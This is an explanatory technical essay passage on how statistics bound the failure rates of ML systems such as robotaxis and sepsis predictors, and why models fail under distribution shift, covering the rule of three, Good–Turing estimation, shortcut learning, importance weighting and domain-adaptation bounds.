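The clean record in Los Angeles is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes there than human drivers. In Austin it is only just enough. In Atlanta, the cars could have a worse rate than human drivers and still have got through 8.6 million miles without a serious crash. (The Atlanta figures don't suggest that they are worse. There just isn't enough driving to tell from that city alone.)

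Other fleets are much further behind. Tesla announced in December 2026 that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, although Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving. Even if nobody had died over those miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

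Safety engineers sometimes aim much higher than human performance. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) cites an acceptable risk of one death in 100 million hours, using a lorry on a motorway as the example. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target takes 300 million hours without a death. A thousand lorries running without a break would need 34 years to reach that total. At 60 miles an hour, they would cover 18 billion miles, about 60 times Waymo's total.

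### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A failure rate lumps all situations together. The company may also want to know how much of the town its data have missed. Suppose it logs 10,000 street scenes, sorts them into kinds, and finds 120 kinds that appear exactly once. The statistician I. J. Good published a way to use this count in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The estimated probability that the next scene will be of a new kind is

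$$\frac{N_1}{n}=\frac{120}{10{,}000}=1.2\%$$

where $N_1$ is the number of kinds that appear once. To see why this works, take one scene out of the log and check whether the other 9,999 include another of its kind. For 120 of the scenes, they don't. If all the scenes come independently from the same distribution, the next scene is in the same position as the one taken out, so it should be new about 1.2% of the time.

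The algebra is short. If kind $k$ has probability $p_k$, the chance that it turns up exactly once in $n$ scenes is $np_k(1-p_k)^{n-1}$. Adding up over all kinds and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_1]}{n}=\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^{n-1}$$

Each term on the right is the chance that kind $k$ comes next, times the chance that it did not appear in the previous $n-1$ scenes. The sum is therefore the expected probability of meeting a new kind after $n-1$ scenes, and with 10,000 scenes, one more barely changes that probability. Nobody knows how many kinds exist, but the company doesn't need that number.

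The estimate depends on the scenes being independent. If the camera saved every scene twice, no kind would appear exactly once and the estimate would drop to zero, even though the company had learned nothing new. Consecutive frames of video would also make the town look better covered than it is.

The answer also depends on how people sort the scenes into kinds. If the only kinds are "person", "vehicle" and "other obstacle", all three will appear thousands of times and the estimate will be zero. If two scenes count as the same kind only when every pixel matches, every scene is unique and the estimate is 100%. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, surrounded by reflected red light, is an edge case for a robotaxi. Filing that scene under "child near road" would hide the unusual clothing, just as "person in the road" did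 for the construction worker in yellow.

For safety, a sorting scheme should group two scenes only if the system handles them equally well. But engineers would need to know in advance which differences cause the model to make mistakes, and they often learn this from its failures. The 1.2% is therefore the rate of new kinds under one particular scheme. It could overstate the danger, because the robot may handle most new things well, or understate it, because the scheme may group scenes that differ in important ways. The estimate also doesn't show whether the missing 1.2% consists of a few hundred kinds or a million, or how much harm they could do.

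### When hazards are spread over very many kinds

The number of kinds of rare situation matters if engineers plan to make a driverless car safe by test-driving it and fixing the failures they find. Liu and Feng (2022) describe a "long-tail challenge" for these cars, which must handle a seemingly endless supply of dangerous situations, each improbable. Philip Koopman, who wrote the essay with the raincoat example, had earlier worked out how such a long tail would affect testing.

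Suppose that once every 1,000 miles, a vehicle meets a hazard it can't handle. A million miles of testing will then produce about 1,000 of these events. If they come from 10 equally common kinds of hazard, each kind will turn up about 100 times. The engineers can study them all and, with luck, fix them all.

Now suppose the same hazard rate is spread over 100,000 equally likely kinds. The company again records about 1,000 events, but they include about 995 different kinds, nearly all of which appear only once. If the engineers fix every one perfectly, they remove about 1% of the hazard, so the vehicle meets a hazard it can't handle every 1,010 miles instead of every 1,000. Halving the hazard this way would take about 69 million miles, and removing 99% would take about 460 million, compared with 46,000 if there were only 10 kinds.

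Koopman (2018) used larger numbers in slides for a NASA workshop. He assumed a billion miles of testing with a dangerous surprise every million miles, or 1,000 surprises in total. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, testers see each about 10 times. If there are 100,000 kinds, they see only 1% of them, and fixing those gives no real improvement.

A real tail would probably mix common and rare hazards, which can make early progress misleading. Suppose 10 common kinds of hazard account for half of all encounters, and 100,000 rare kinds account for the other half. After the first million miles, the engineers have fixed all the common kinds, and the distance between hazards has doubled to about 2,010 miles. The next million miles raises it only to about 2,020, far less than anyone extrapolating from the first million would expect. In a blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018),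 Koopman warned that a heavy tail of surprises could defeat a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing.

Whether roads are like this is an empirical question, and Koopman's slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". Engineers can use the Good–Turing estimate to look for such a tail. In the example with 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 events would be the only one of their kind, so the estimated share of the hazard from kinds still unseen would be 99%, which is correct. With 10 kinds, the estimate would be zero.

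The calculation also assumes that each fix repairs only one kind. Suppose instead that the 100,000 kinds fall into 2,000 families of 50, and a fix for one member works for the whole family. The first million miles would then remove about 39% of the hazard instead of 1%. A learned model might generalize this way if, for example, new images of one oddly dressed pedestrian improved its recognition of others. General caution can help too, since a car that slows down for anything it can't identify doesn't need a separate fix for every strange object. The strength of the heavy-tail argument therefore depends on how well fixes generalize.

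A heavy tail also doesn't make a measured failure rate wrong. The two versions of the example have the same rate, one hazard per 1,000 miles, and a representative test would measure it equally well in both. Waymo's low crash rates already include whatever rare situations its cars met, in roughly the proportion in which they occur. Waymo argues that its rates could not be so low if its cars were unable to handle many of the difficult situations human drivers face. This is fair evidence about the average so far, but it doesn't show that the remaining failures will be easy to find and remove.

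### Simulation and deliberate collection

Waiting for rare cases to turn up is slow. By the rule of three, the company needs about $3/p$ scenes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least once a situation that occurs in a fraction $p$ of scenes. If a guide dog appears in one scene in 20,000, that is 60,000 scenes. If the model needs 1,000 examples to learn from, the company would have to record about 20 million scenes.

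Combinations of rare conditions need far more data. If three conditions each occur independently in 1% of scenes, all three occur together in one scene in a million. A dataset would need about three million scenes to have a 95% chance of including that combination at least once.

Dietterich recommends deliberately collecting data to cover every scenario, instead of relying on existing data. For example, the company could hire a trainer to walk guide dogs past the robot for a week. More examples of rare cases help because, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains, learning methods tend to improve performance on common cases even when this worsens performance on rare ones.

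Deliberate collection assumes that somebody knows what to collect, so it works well for guide dogs and not at all for hazards nobody has thought of. It also assumes that the collected cases are informative about the cases between them. The National Academies call this a form of smoothness: an input between two training examples should get an answer between their two answers. Dietterich proposes a check. For neighbouring training examples $x_1$ and $x_2$, engineers find the largest value of

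$$\left|f(\alpha x_1+(1-\alpha)x_2)-\big[\alpha f(x_1)+(1-\alpha)f(x_2)\big]\right|$$

as $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the model sets the robot's speed at 4 km/h in light rain and 2 km/h in heavy rain. In rain halfway between, the straight line gives 3 km/h, so a model that chose 8 km/h would fail badly. The check catches erratic behaviour between examples, but it can't reveal whether the straight line is right. If the pavement becomes slippery at some point between light and heavy rain, the correct speed may drop suddenly. Dietterich adds that the available methods for computing the maximum may not scale.

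Simulation goes further, because engineers can create situations that would be too dangerous to stage. Suppose a child runs out in front of the robot once in 100,000 miles. The company simulates 10,000 such cases, and the robot hits the child in three. The estimated rate is

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000}\times\frac{3}{10{,}000}=3\times10^{-9}\text{ per mile}$$

or three collisions per billion miles. Meeting that many children on real streets would have taken a billion miles of driving. But the company still needs real data for the first factor. If children actually run out once in 10,000 miles, the risk is ten times higher. Situations missing from the simulator add nothing to the estimate, however often they happen outside.

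The second factor depends on how accurate the simulator is. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. In simulation, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, because road mileage is still too small to judge them from driving data alone. However, it relies on simulated sensors and road users behaving like real ones, and a collection of human crashes leaves out mistakes that only a machine would make. When engineers also train on simulated data, any difference between simulated and real scenes becomes another distribution shift, which the National Academies call "sim-to-real shift".

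### If the road or the software changes

Like any sample, a clean record is a reliable guide only if conditions stay the same. One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, agrees with Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but points out that the system itself must also stay the same.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo pools miles from different software releases. It says that splitting them would leave too little data for each release, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that it approves each new release through a separate process. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the fleet's average effect, but the rule of three,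 applied strictly, restarts the count at $n=0$ with each new release.

New roads raise the same problem. Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in California in November 2025. A year later, as Sataua reports, the state barred its driverless cars from freeways after several had entered an active construction closure and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt. The 271.3 million miles in Waymo's safety comparison could not have set an upper limit on how often such failures happen, because they were all driven on surface streets.

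The robot company's figures would become outdated just as easily. The 1.2% chance of a new kind of scene applies to the streets in the company's log as they were when it recorded them. If a school opens on the route, children may run out far more often than once in 100,000 miles, and the simulated collision rate will be wrong even if the simulator is perfect. A clean record limits the failure rate $p$ only while $p$ stays the same.

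## Why does a model that passed its tests fail when its environment changes?

A model's failure rate can rise without anyone touching the model. Write $P$ for the training distribution and $Q$ for the deployment distribution. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, splits the risk in deployment into two parts:

$$R_Q(f)=R_P(f)+\Delta_{P\to Q}(f)$$

The first part is the risk under the old conditions, which a test on held-out data can estimate. The second is the change in risk when the distribution changes, and the test contains no information about it. This change can be negative, since some new environments are easier than the old one, but at least five mechanisms can cause a large increase. Most of the measured cases come from hospitals, which record what happens to their patients and often run the same software in many places.

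### Rare cases become common

The robot's error rate rose before Christmas because the scenes it handled badly became more common. The same can happen when the robot moves to a place where rare scenes are more common. If it gets 1% of common scenes wrong and 20% of rare ones, its overall error is 1.19% in a warehouse where 1% of scenes are the rare kind, and 6.7% on a pavement where 30% are. The increase equals the change in the share of rare scenes times the difference between the two error rates, or $0.29\times0.19$, which is about 5.5 percentage points.

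A model that did equally well on both kinds of scene would lose no accuracy, but ordinary training tends to favour common cases, and careless data collection can hide the model's weakness on rare ones. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a handwriting data set whose makers throw out illegible characters, so a test on that data contains fewer hard cases than real handwriting does.

The mix of patients can greatly affect how often a model raises false alarms. Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, supplies a widely used model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The second version updates the score, which runs from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined that version's scores for 31,951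 hospital stays in and around Boston. Among patients who did not develop sepsis, a threshold of 25 produced false alarms for 0.8% of those under 34, 8.9% of those aged 34 to 69 and 32.2% of those over 69.

Patients over 69 made up just under a quarter of the patients without sepsis, so the overall false-alarm rate was 12.4%. In a hospital where they made up half and the younger groups kept their relative sizes, the same three error rates would give an overall rate of about 19%.

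The share of patients who actually have the disease matters too. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied the same version in four US health systems. At Oregon Health & Science University, the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases also flagged 12% of the other patients, and 6.4% of all patients in the analysis developed sepsis. The share of flagged patients who went on to develop it was therefore about

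$$\frac{0.60\times0.064}{0.60\times0.064+0.12\times0.936}\approx25\%$$

At MetroHealth, a Cleveland health system, only 1.8% of patients developed sepsis. If the model had made errors there at the same rates as in Oregon, only 8% of the patients it flagged would have had sepsis.

The area under the curve (AUC), a popular summary of accuracy, would not show this change. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC always compares one sick patient with one healthy one, it stays the same if only the proportion of sick patients changes, so it can hold steady while the model produces many more false alarms.

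### The model uses a cue that held only in the training data

Suppose people in the warehouse wear bright safety vests. The robot's model could learn to wait when it recognises a person's shape or when it recognises a vest.

Suppose that in training "wait" and "drive on" are equally common, shape gives the right answer 80% of the time, and the vest gives it 95% of the time. If the two kinds of evidence err independently and equally often in both directions, the most accurate rule is to follow the vest whenever they conflict. The model is then right 95% of the time. On a street where vests are unrelated to the right answer, its accuracy falls to 50%, although shape alone would still have given 80%.

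Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems to measure how well neural networks detect pneumonia in images from other hospitals. A network trained on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH images and 0.695 on images from Mount Sinai in New York. A network trained on Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.802 on new images from Mount Sinai and 0.717 on images from the NIH.

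A network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on a test set that mixed new images from both, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone.

The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of NIH images, so knowing the hospital helped a lot in predicting the label. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. If we rank images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, a random pneumonia image ranks above a random non-pneumonia image about 73% of the time and ties with it about 25% of the time. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they tried this on their test set.

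A separate network also identified the hospital correctly for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. This alone doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue, so Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each source and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two. A network trained on data where pneumonia was about ten times as common at one source as at the other did better on a mixed test set than a network trained on evenly divided cases. The advantage did not carry over to the third hospital system, in Indiana.

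That is good evidence that the network exploited the difference between hospitals. The size of the loss in Indiana is much less certain, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. The combined network's AUC in Indiana was 0.815, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885. For the two networks trained on images from a single source, the drop in Indiana was too small to distinguish from chance.

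Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups built neural networks to detect the disease in X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals outside their training data. The researchers had expected images from a single region to contain fewer misleading cues, but models trained on such images also did well only on test images from the same source.

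Removing the cues one by one is hard. For *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, researchers dealt with large age differences between patient groups, removed image-processing artefacts and cropped the pictures to the lungs. The networks could still identify where an image came from. A hospital might, for example, keep a particular X-ray machine in its COVID-19 ward, so that any trace of the machine in an image would indicate the diagnosis. A list of cues to remove has the same closed-world problem as a list of hazards, because it may leave some out.

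### Models that agree in testing differ in use

Even when no single cue causes the failure, the data may not determine which rule a model should learn. According to the National Academies, the data serve as a learned component's specification, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every combination of inputs. Many models can satisfy this specification equally well and still behave differently on inputs the data don't cover.

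Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google called this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained the same kinds of model several times, changing only incidental details such as the random numbers that set a network's starting point. The copies scored almost the same on ordinary test data but differed much more on harder tests, such as distorted photographs or eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training data. Nickel's tables of film ratings likewise matched on the recorded data but differed on the rest.

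Testing can't prevent this. When two models give different answers, at least one is wrong. So if two copies of the robot's model each get 2% of warehouse images wrong, they can disagree on at most 4% of those images. Their warehouse error rates don't limit how often they disagree on the pavement. If they disagree on 30% of pavement images, their error rates there must add up to at least 30%, so the worse copy gets at least 15% wrong.

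The company can measure that disagreement without labelling any pavement images, so it is a warning sign that is easy to check. Agreement is less informative, because if every copy has learned to wait for safety vests, they will all make the same mistakes.

### Sensors, records or working practices change

A model has access only to measurements of the world. A robot's images change when its operator fits a different camera, even if the street stays the same. A sepsis model depends on when staff take blood, what they enter in the record and how the hospital defines sepsis.

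Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic's own tests at three sites gave an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. An outside evaluation in 2021, led by Andrew Wong, found an AUC of 0.63. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases in that study, and that 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

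Later evaluations mostly confirmed the fall. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and arrived at an AUC of 0.65. It also put the heterogeneity index at 99.7%, which means that almost all of the variation between results reflected real differences between settings rather than chance. A single figure for the model's accuracy is therefore of little use to any particular hospital. (A large fall is not inevitable. For Epic's model of unplanned readmissions, the company reported 0.73 at one site, and the pooled outside result was 0.70.)

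It is hard to say how much of the sepsis model's drop in performance came from a changed environment. Wong and colleagues suggest that two design choices may have contributed. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, and its developers compared its predictions with labels that were not based on clinical criteria. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model was partly detecting their suspicion. That input means something different wherever doctors order antibiotics earlier, later or for other reasons. A difference in labels, by contrast, would produce a gap between the developer's figures and the hospital's even if the two had identical patients.

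The COVID-19 pandemic changed hospitals' patients and practices at the same time. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that sepsis alerts rose when COVID-19 arrived, although the hospitals had fewer patients. Hospitals had postponed planned operations, which left them with sicker patients on average, and COVID-19 shares several signs with sepsis. The rise doesn't show by itself that the model had become less accurate, because severe COVID-19 can lead to sepsis, but it gave staff more alerts to handle during an emergency.

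Epic released the second version in 2022. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the first version. The 2026 study of four health systems covered 227,091 patient encounters between 2023 and 2025. All four had tuned the new version on data from their own past patients before switching it on.

| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Cases that began in the emergency department |
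|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 39% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 44% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 72% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 60% |

The new version had a higher AUC than the old one at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, while the new version's roughly matched or exceeded the range of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But scores were not comparable across sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

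Wong and colleagues think sepsis is easier to predict when it starts before patients reach the hospital than when it develops there. The table roughly fits that explanation, but four sites are too few to separate it from other differences between them, such as how complicated the patients' illnesses were.

Laboratory routine also mattered. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if there is no complete blood count yet. Patients who met the definition of sepsis during that hour without a blood count had no usable score, and the study excluded them. They made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan, so the AUC figures cover a smaller share of Michigan's patients with sepsis. A faster laboratory could make the same model useful to more patients.

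Such figures also depend on how the researchers scored the model. For the same model and patients, Tuttle and colleagues got an AUC of 0.86 when they judged each hospital stay by its highest relevant score, but 0.62 when they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. A hospital that compared its own hourly result with a developer's result per stay could easily conclude that its environment had caused a drop that came from the scoring method.

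### People respond to the system

Using a model can itself change the data. Pedestrians who learn that the robot always stops may start stepping in front of it, which would make it stop more often than it did in any test. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, warn of such feedback loops and cite predictive policing. If a model sends police to a district, they record more crime there, and the new records seem to justify sending them again.

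Using a model can change the data it encounters. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues represent this by writing the data distribution as $D(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the model in use. The usual response to changed data is to retrain, but using the retrained model changes the data again.

Suppose the robot predicts how many seconds people will take to clear its path and waits that long. Without a robot they take 4 seconds on average. With a patient robot they dawdle, and each extra second of predicted waiting adds half a second to the time they take. If the company keeps retraining the model on the latest data, the prediction follows

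$$\theta_{t+1}=4+0.5\,\theta_t$$

The prediction starts at 4 seconds, rises to 6, 7, then 7.5, and eventually levels off at 8. If each second of waiting added 1.2 seconds instead, it would go from 4 to 8.8 to 14.6 and keep growing.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles in this way if $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$. Here $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data respond to the model, $\gamma$ how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point, and $\beta$ how quickly the slope of the loss can change. With squared error in the robot example, $\gamma/\beta$ is 1, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 meets the condition but 1.2 doesn't. A stable prediction can still be undesirable. At 8 seconds the robot's predictions are accurate, but it spends twice as long standing still.

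When a hospital model's alerts influence treatment, they can make the model look better or worse than it is. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, which helps a doubtful alert count as correct. Early treatment may also keep a patient from meeting the definition, so that a useful alert counts as a false alarm.

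Wong and colleagues looked for such effects by comparing the rate of sepsis before and after the new version went live, and found no significant difference. All four systems had also been using the first version for alerts, so doctors were already responding to a model. This is reassuring, although opposite effects could have cancelled out. Tuttle and colleagues avoided this problem because staff at their hospitals could not see the new version's scores at the time.

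### Reweighting the old data

If only the mix of cases has changed, engineers may be able to correct for it with the data they already have. The method is called importance weighting, and it resembles the correction for unequal sampling in a survey. Let $p$ and $q$ be the frequencies of each case in training and in deployment. Multiplying and dividing by $p$ gives

$$R_Q(f)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\,L(f(x),y)=\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\frac{q(X,Y)}{p(X,Y)}\,L(f(X),Y)\right]$$

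The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution, so the company can estimate it from warehouse images. Under covariate shift, the ratio simplifies to $q(x)/p(x)$, which engineers can estimate without labels for the pavement images.

The robot misclassifies 1% of common scenes and 20% of rare ones. Of 1,000 warehouse test images, 990 are common and 10 are rare. Since rare scenes make up 30% of scenes on the pavement, each rare image gets a weight of $0.30/0.01=30$, and each common one gets $0.70/0.99$, or about 0.71. If the model gets 10 common images and 2 rare ones wrong, the weighted error is $(10\times0.71+2\times30)/1000$, or about 6.7%, which is the error rate we expect on the pavement.

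The estimate is correct on average but shaky. One more mistake on a rare image would raise it to 9.7%. Statisticians describe this loss of precision with the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{9495}\approx105$$

By this measure, the 1,000 weighted warehouse images are worth about 105 images from the pavement.

When a kind of case is missing from the training data, $p$ is zero and the ratio is undefined. Zhao includes a short proof that no method can fill this gap. Suppose kerbs appear in 10% of pavement images and in none of the warehouse images. Suppose also that two towns are identical except that the robot should wait at every kerb in one and drive on at every kerb in the other. The warehouse data are the same for both towns, so training gives the same model. Whatever that model does at a kerb is wrong in one of the towns,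 so its error rates in the two towns add up to at least 10%, and in at least one town it gets at least 5% of images wrong.

Importance weighting also fails under concept shift, such as when the white stripes mean "drive on" in the warehouse but "wait" on the street. If stripes are more common on the street, the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ gives more weight to the striped warehouse images, so training reinforces the wrong answer. The full ratio $q(x,y)/p(x,y)$ would reflect the change in meaning, but estimating it requires labelled images from the street.

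Weighting the training images may also have little effect on a large network. If the network gives the right answer for every training image, its weighted training error is zero however the images are weighted.

### Limits on error in a new environment

Suppose the company has labelled warehouse images and unlabelled pavement images. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what it can conclude about errors on the pavement. They consider questions with two possible answers, such as whether or not to wait, and a class $\mathcal{H}$ of models from which training selects one. For every model $h$ in the class,

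$$\epsilon_T(h)\le\epsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S,D_T)+\lambda$$

The left-hand side is the model's error in the target environment, the pavement, and $\epsilon_S(h)$ is its error in the source environment, the warehouse.

The middle term, $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$, measures the difference between the two environments using pairs of models from $\mathcal{H}$. Each pair disagrees at some rate in the warehouse and at some rate on the pavement, and the term is the largest gap between these two rates for any pair. Engineers can estimate it without labels, because disagreement doesn't depend on which model is right.

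The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that a single model in the class can achieve across both environments, and $h^*$ is the model that achieves it. If $\lambda$ is large, no model in the class does well in both.

Suppose the robot's model has 2% error in the warehouse. The pair of models whose disagreement rate differs most between the two places disagrees on 4% of warehouse images and 34% of pavement images, so the middle term is 30%. The best joint model has 1% error in the warehouse and 2% on the pavement, so $\lambda$ is 3%. By the bound, the robot's model has at most 2% + 30% + 3% = 35% error on the pavement.

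The proof builds on the same facts about disagreement as the comparison of two copies above. Write $\epsilon(h,h^*)$ for how often $h$ and $h^*$ disagree. If $h$ is wrong on a pavement image, then either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, which gives

$$\epsilon_T(h)\le\epsilon_T(h^*)+\epsilon_T(h,h^*)$$

By definition, the two models' disagreement rate on the pavement exceeds their rate in the warehouse by at most $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$. They can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so in the warehouse $\epsilon_S(h,h^*)\le\epsilon_S(h)+\epsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding the pieces gives the bound, with $\lambda=\epsilon_S(h^*)+\epsilon_T(h^*)$. When engineers estimate the middle term from a finite number of images, the bound has an extra term that shrinks with more images and grows with the flexibility of the class.

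For modern networks the guarantee is often too weak to use. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a closely related divergence by training a classifier to tell the two environments apart. Zech and colleagues' network could tell the NIH from Mount Sinai more than 99.9% of the time, which would push the middle term close to 100%. The bound would then allow any error rate, but the pneumonia network trained at the NIH only fell from 0.750 to 0.695. A large divergence is a reason to test a model again, but it doesn't prove that the model will fail.

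The term $\lambda$ is a bigger problem, because nobody can calculate it without labels from the new environment. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) asked whether engineers could do without it. They considered three assumptions: that the unlabelled inputs look similar in both environments, that some model in the class does well in both, and that the right answer for each input stays the same (covariate shift). If either of the first two is missing, no method is guaranteed to succeed without labels from the new environment, even if the other two assumptions hold.

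Covariate shift means that the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input doesn't, which guarantees surprisingly little about whether a model will keep working. Suppose a sensor gives readings from 1 to 100, and the available models say "wait" on one side of a threshold and "drive on" on the other. Training contains only odd readings and deployment only even ones. Every threshold splits the two sets in nearly the same proportions, so these models can barely distinguish them. If the right answer is "wait" for every odd reading and "drive on" for every even one, a model that always says "wait" would be perfect in training but wrong every time in deployment. Real sensors rarely behave this way, but engineers who expect a model to work in a new environment are assuming that similar inputs have similar answers, which covariate shift alone doesn't imply.

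Ben-David and colleagues similarly proved that some pairs of tasks look identical in all the data available before deployment, yet reweighting greatly improves the model in one and badly damages it in the other. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner show that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from the new environment, which are usually much cheaper.

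### Do training methods designed for shift work better?

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the training data. Researchers have proposed many alternatives meant to withstand a change of environment, and most need data from several environments, such as several hospitals.

Group distributionally robust optimisation minimises the error in the hospital where it is highest. This helps if a hard group is rare in training but common in use. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features for which the same decision rule is best in every hospital. Risk extrapolation adds a penalty when the error varies between hospitals. In domain-adversarial training, engineers train the network to do its task while making it difficult for a second network to predict which hospital an image came from. Saria and Subbaswamy favour first drawing a diagram of causes and effects, marking the parts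 likely to change, and then building a model that doesn't depend on them.

All of these depend on the choice of environments. If everyone wears a safety vest in every warehouse, Zhao's analysis implies that the data won't show that the vest is an unreliable cue. Hiding the hospital can also backfire when the hospital helps predict the right answer. Hiding it makes the environments look more alike, which lowers the middle term of the bound, but it may also raise $\lambda$.

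Early comparisons found little benefit from training methods designed for distribution shift. In DomainBed, a test suite published in 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz gave each method the same data and the same opportunity for tuning. No method beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one percentage point. WILDS, published by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues the next year, used real shifts such as tissue slides from new hospitals and wildlife photographs from new camera sites. Models did markedly worse in the new places, and the special methods did not close the gap. Zhao concludes that the coverage of the data and the way engineers select the final model can matter as much as the training method.

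Results for tables of data, such as patient or bank records, were similar. In *TableShift* (2023), Josh Gardner and colleagues found that robust training methods could narrow the gap between accuracy in familiar and new conditions, but lowered accuracy in familiar conditions. Narrowing the gap this way is useful only if accuracy in new conditions improves.

A more recent paper, *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a better general model solves the problem. It compared TabPFN v2, a network trained in advance on large numbers of artificial tables, with six other kinds of model, using shifts from TableShift and another collection. TabPFN v2 had outperformed older methods in tests where conditions stayed the same. It performed fairly well under covariate shift when the data set was small and the classes were balanced, but its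 performance dropped substantially under concept shift. Older methods based on decision trees remained the best general choice. Because the study compared kinds of model, it doesn't show how well the special training methods would work with the newest networks.

Labelled data from the new environment are a more dependable help. Ben-David and colleagues analysed how to combine a few such examples with many old ones, by minimising

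$$\alpha\,\hat\epsilon_T(h)+(1-\alpha)\,\hat\epsilon_S(h)$$

where $\hat\epsilon_T$ and $\hat\epsilon_S$ are the errors on the new and the old examples. Setting $\alpha=0$ ignores the new data, and $\alpha=1$ ignores the old. The best value depends on how much the environments differ and how many examples there are of each. When Ben-David and colleagues classified product reviews as positive or negative, values in between did better than using either source alone, and better than giving every example equal weight.

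Hospitals can similarly tune Epic's second sepsis model on their own records. Tuttle and colleagues found an AUC of 0.86 per stay for the untuned version, and they cite a study that found 0.89 for a tuned version. The patients came from different hospitals, so the difference may have nothing to do with tuning. The study of four health systems doesn't isolate the effect of tuning either, because all four had tuned the model before using it. A hospital could measure that effect by running both versions on the same patients without showing clinicians the scores.

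## How does restricting where a system may operate make its data sufficient?

Labelled data from a new environment help, but the robot company may be unable to get them for every street and season. It can instead keep the robot out of conditions it has no data for. If the robot never goes out in snow, its training data don't need to include snow. Engineers of driverless cars routinely restrict their systems this way, and they call the declared set of operating conditions the operational design domain (ODD).

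### How engineers write down an operating domain

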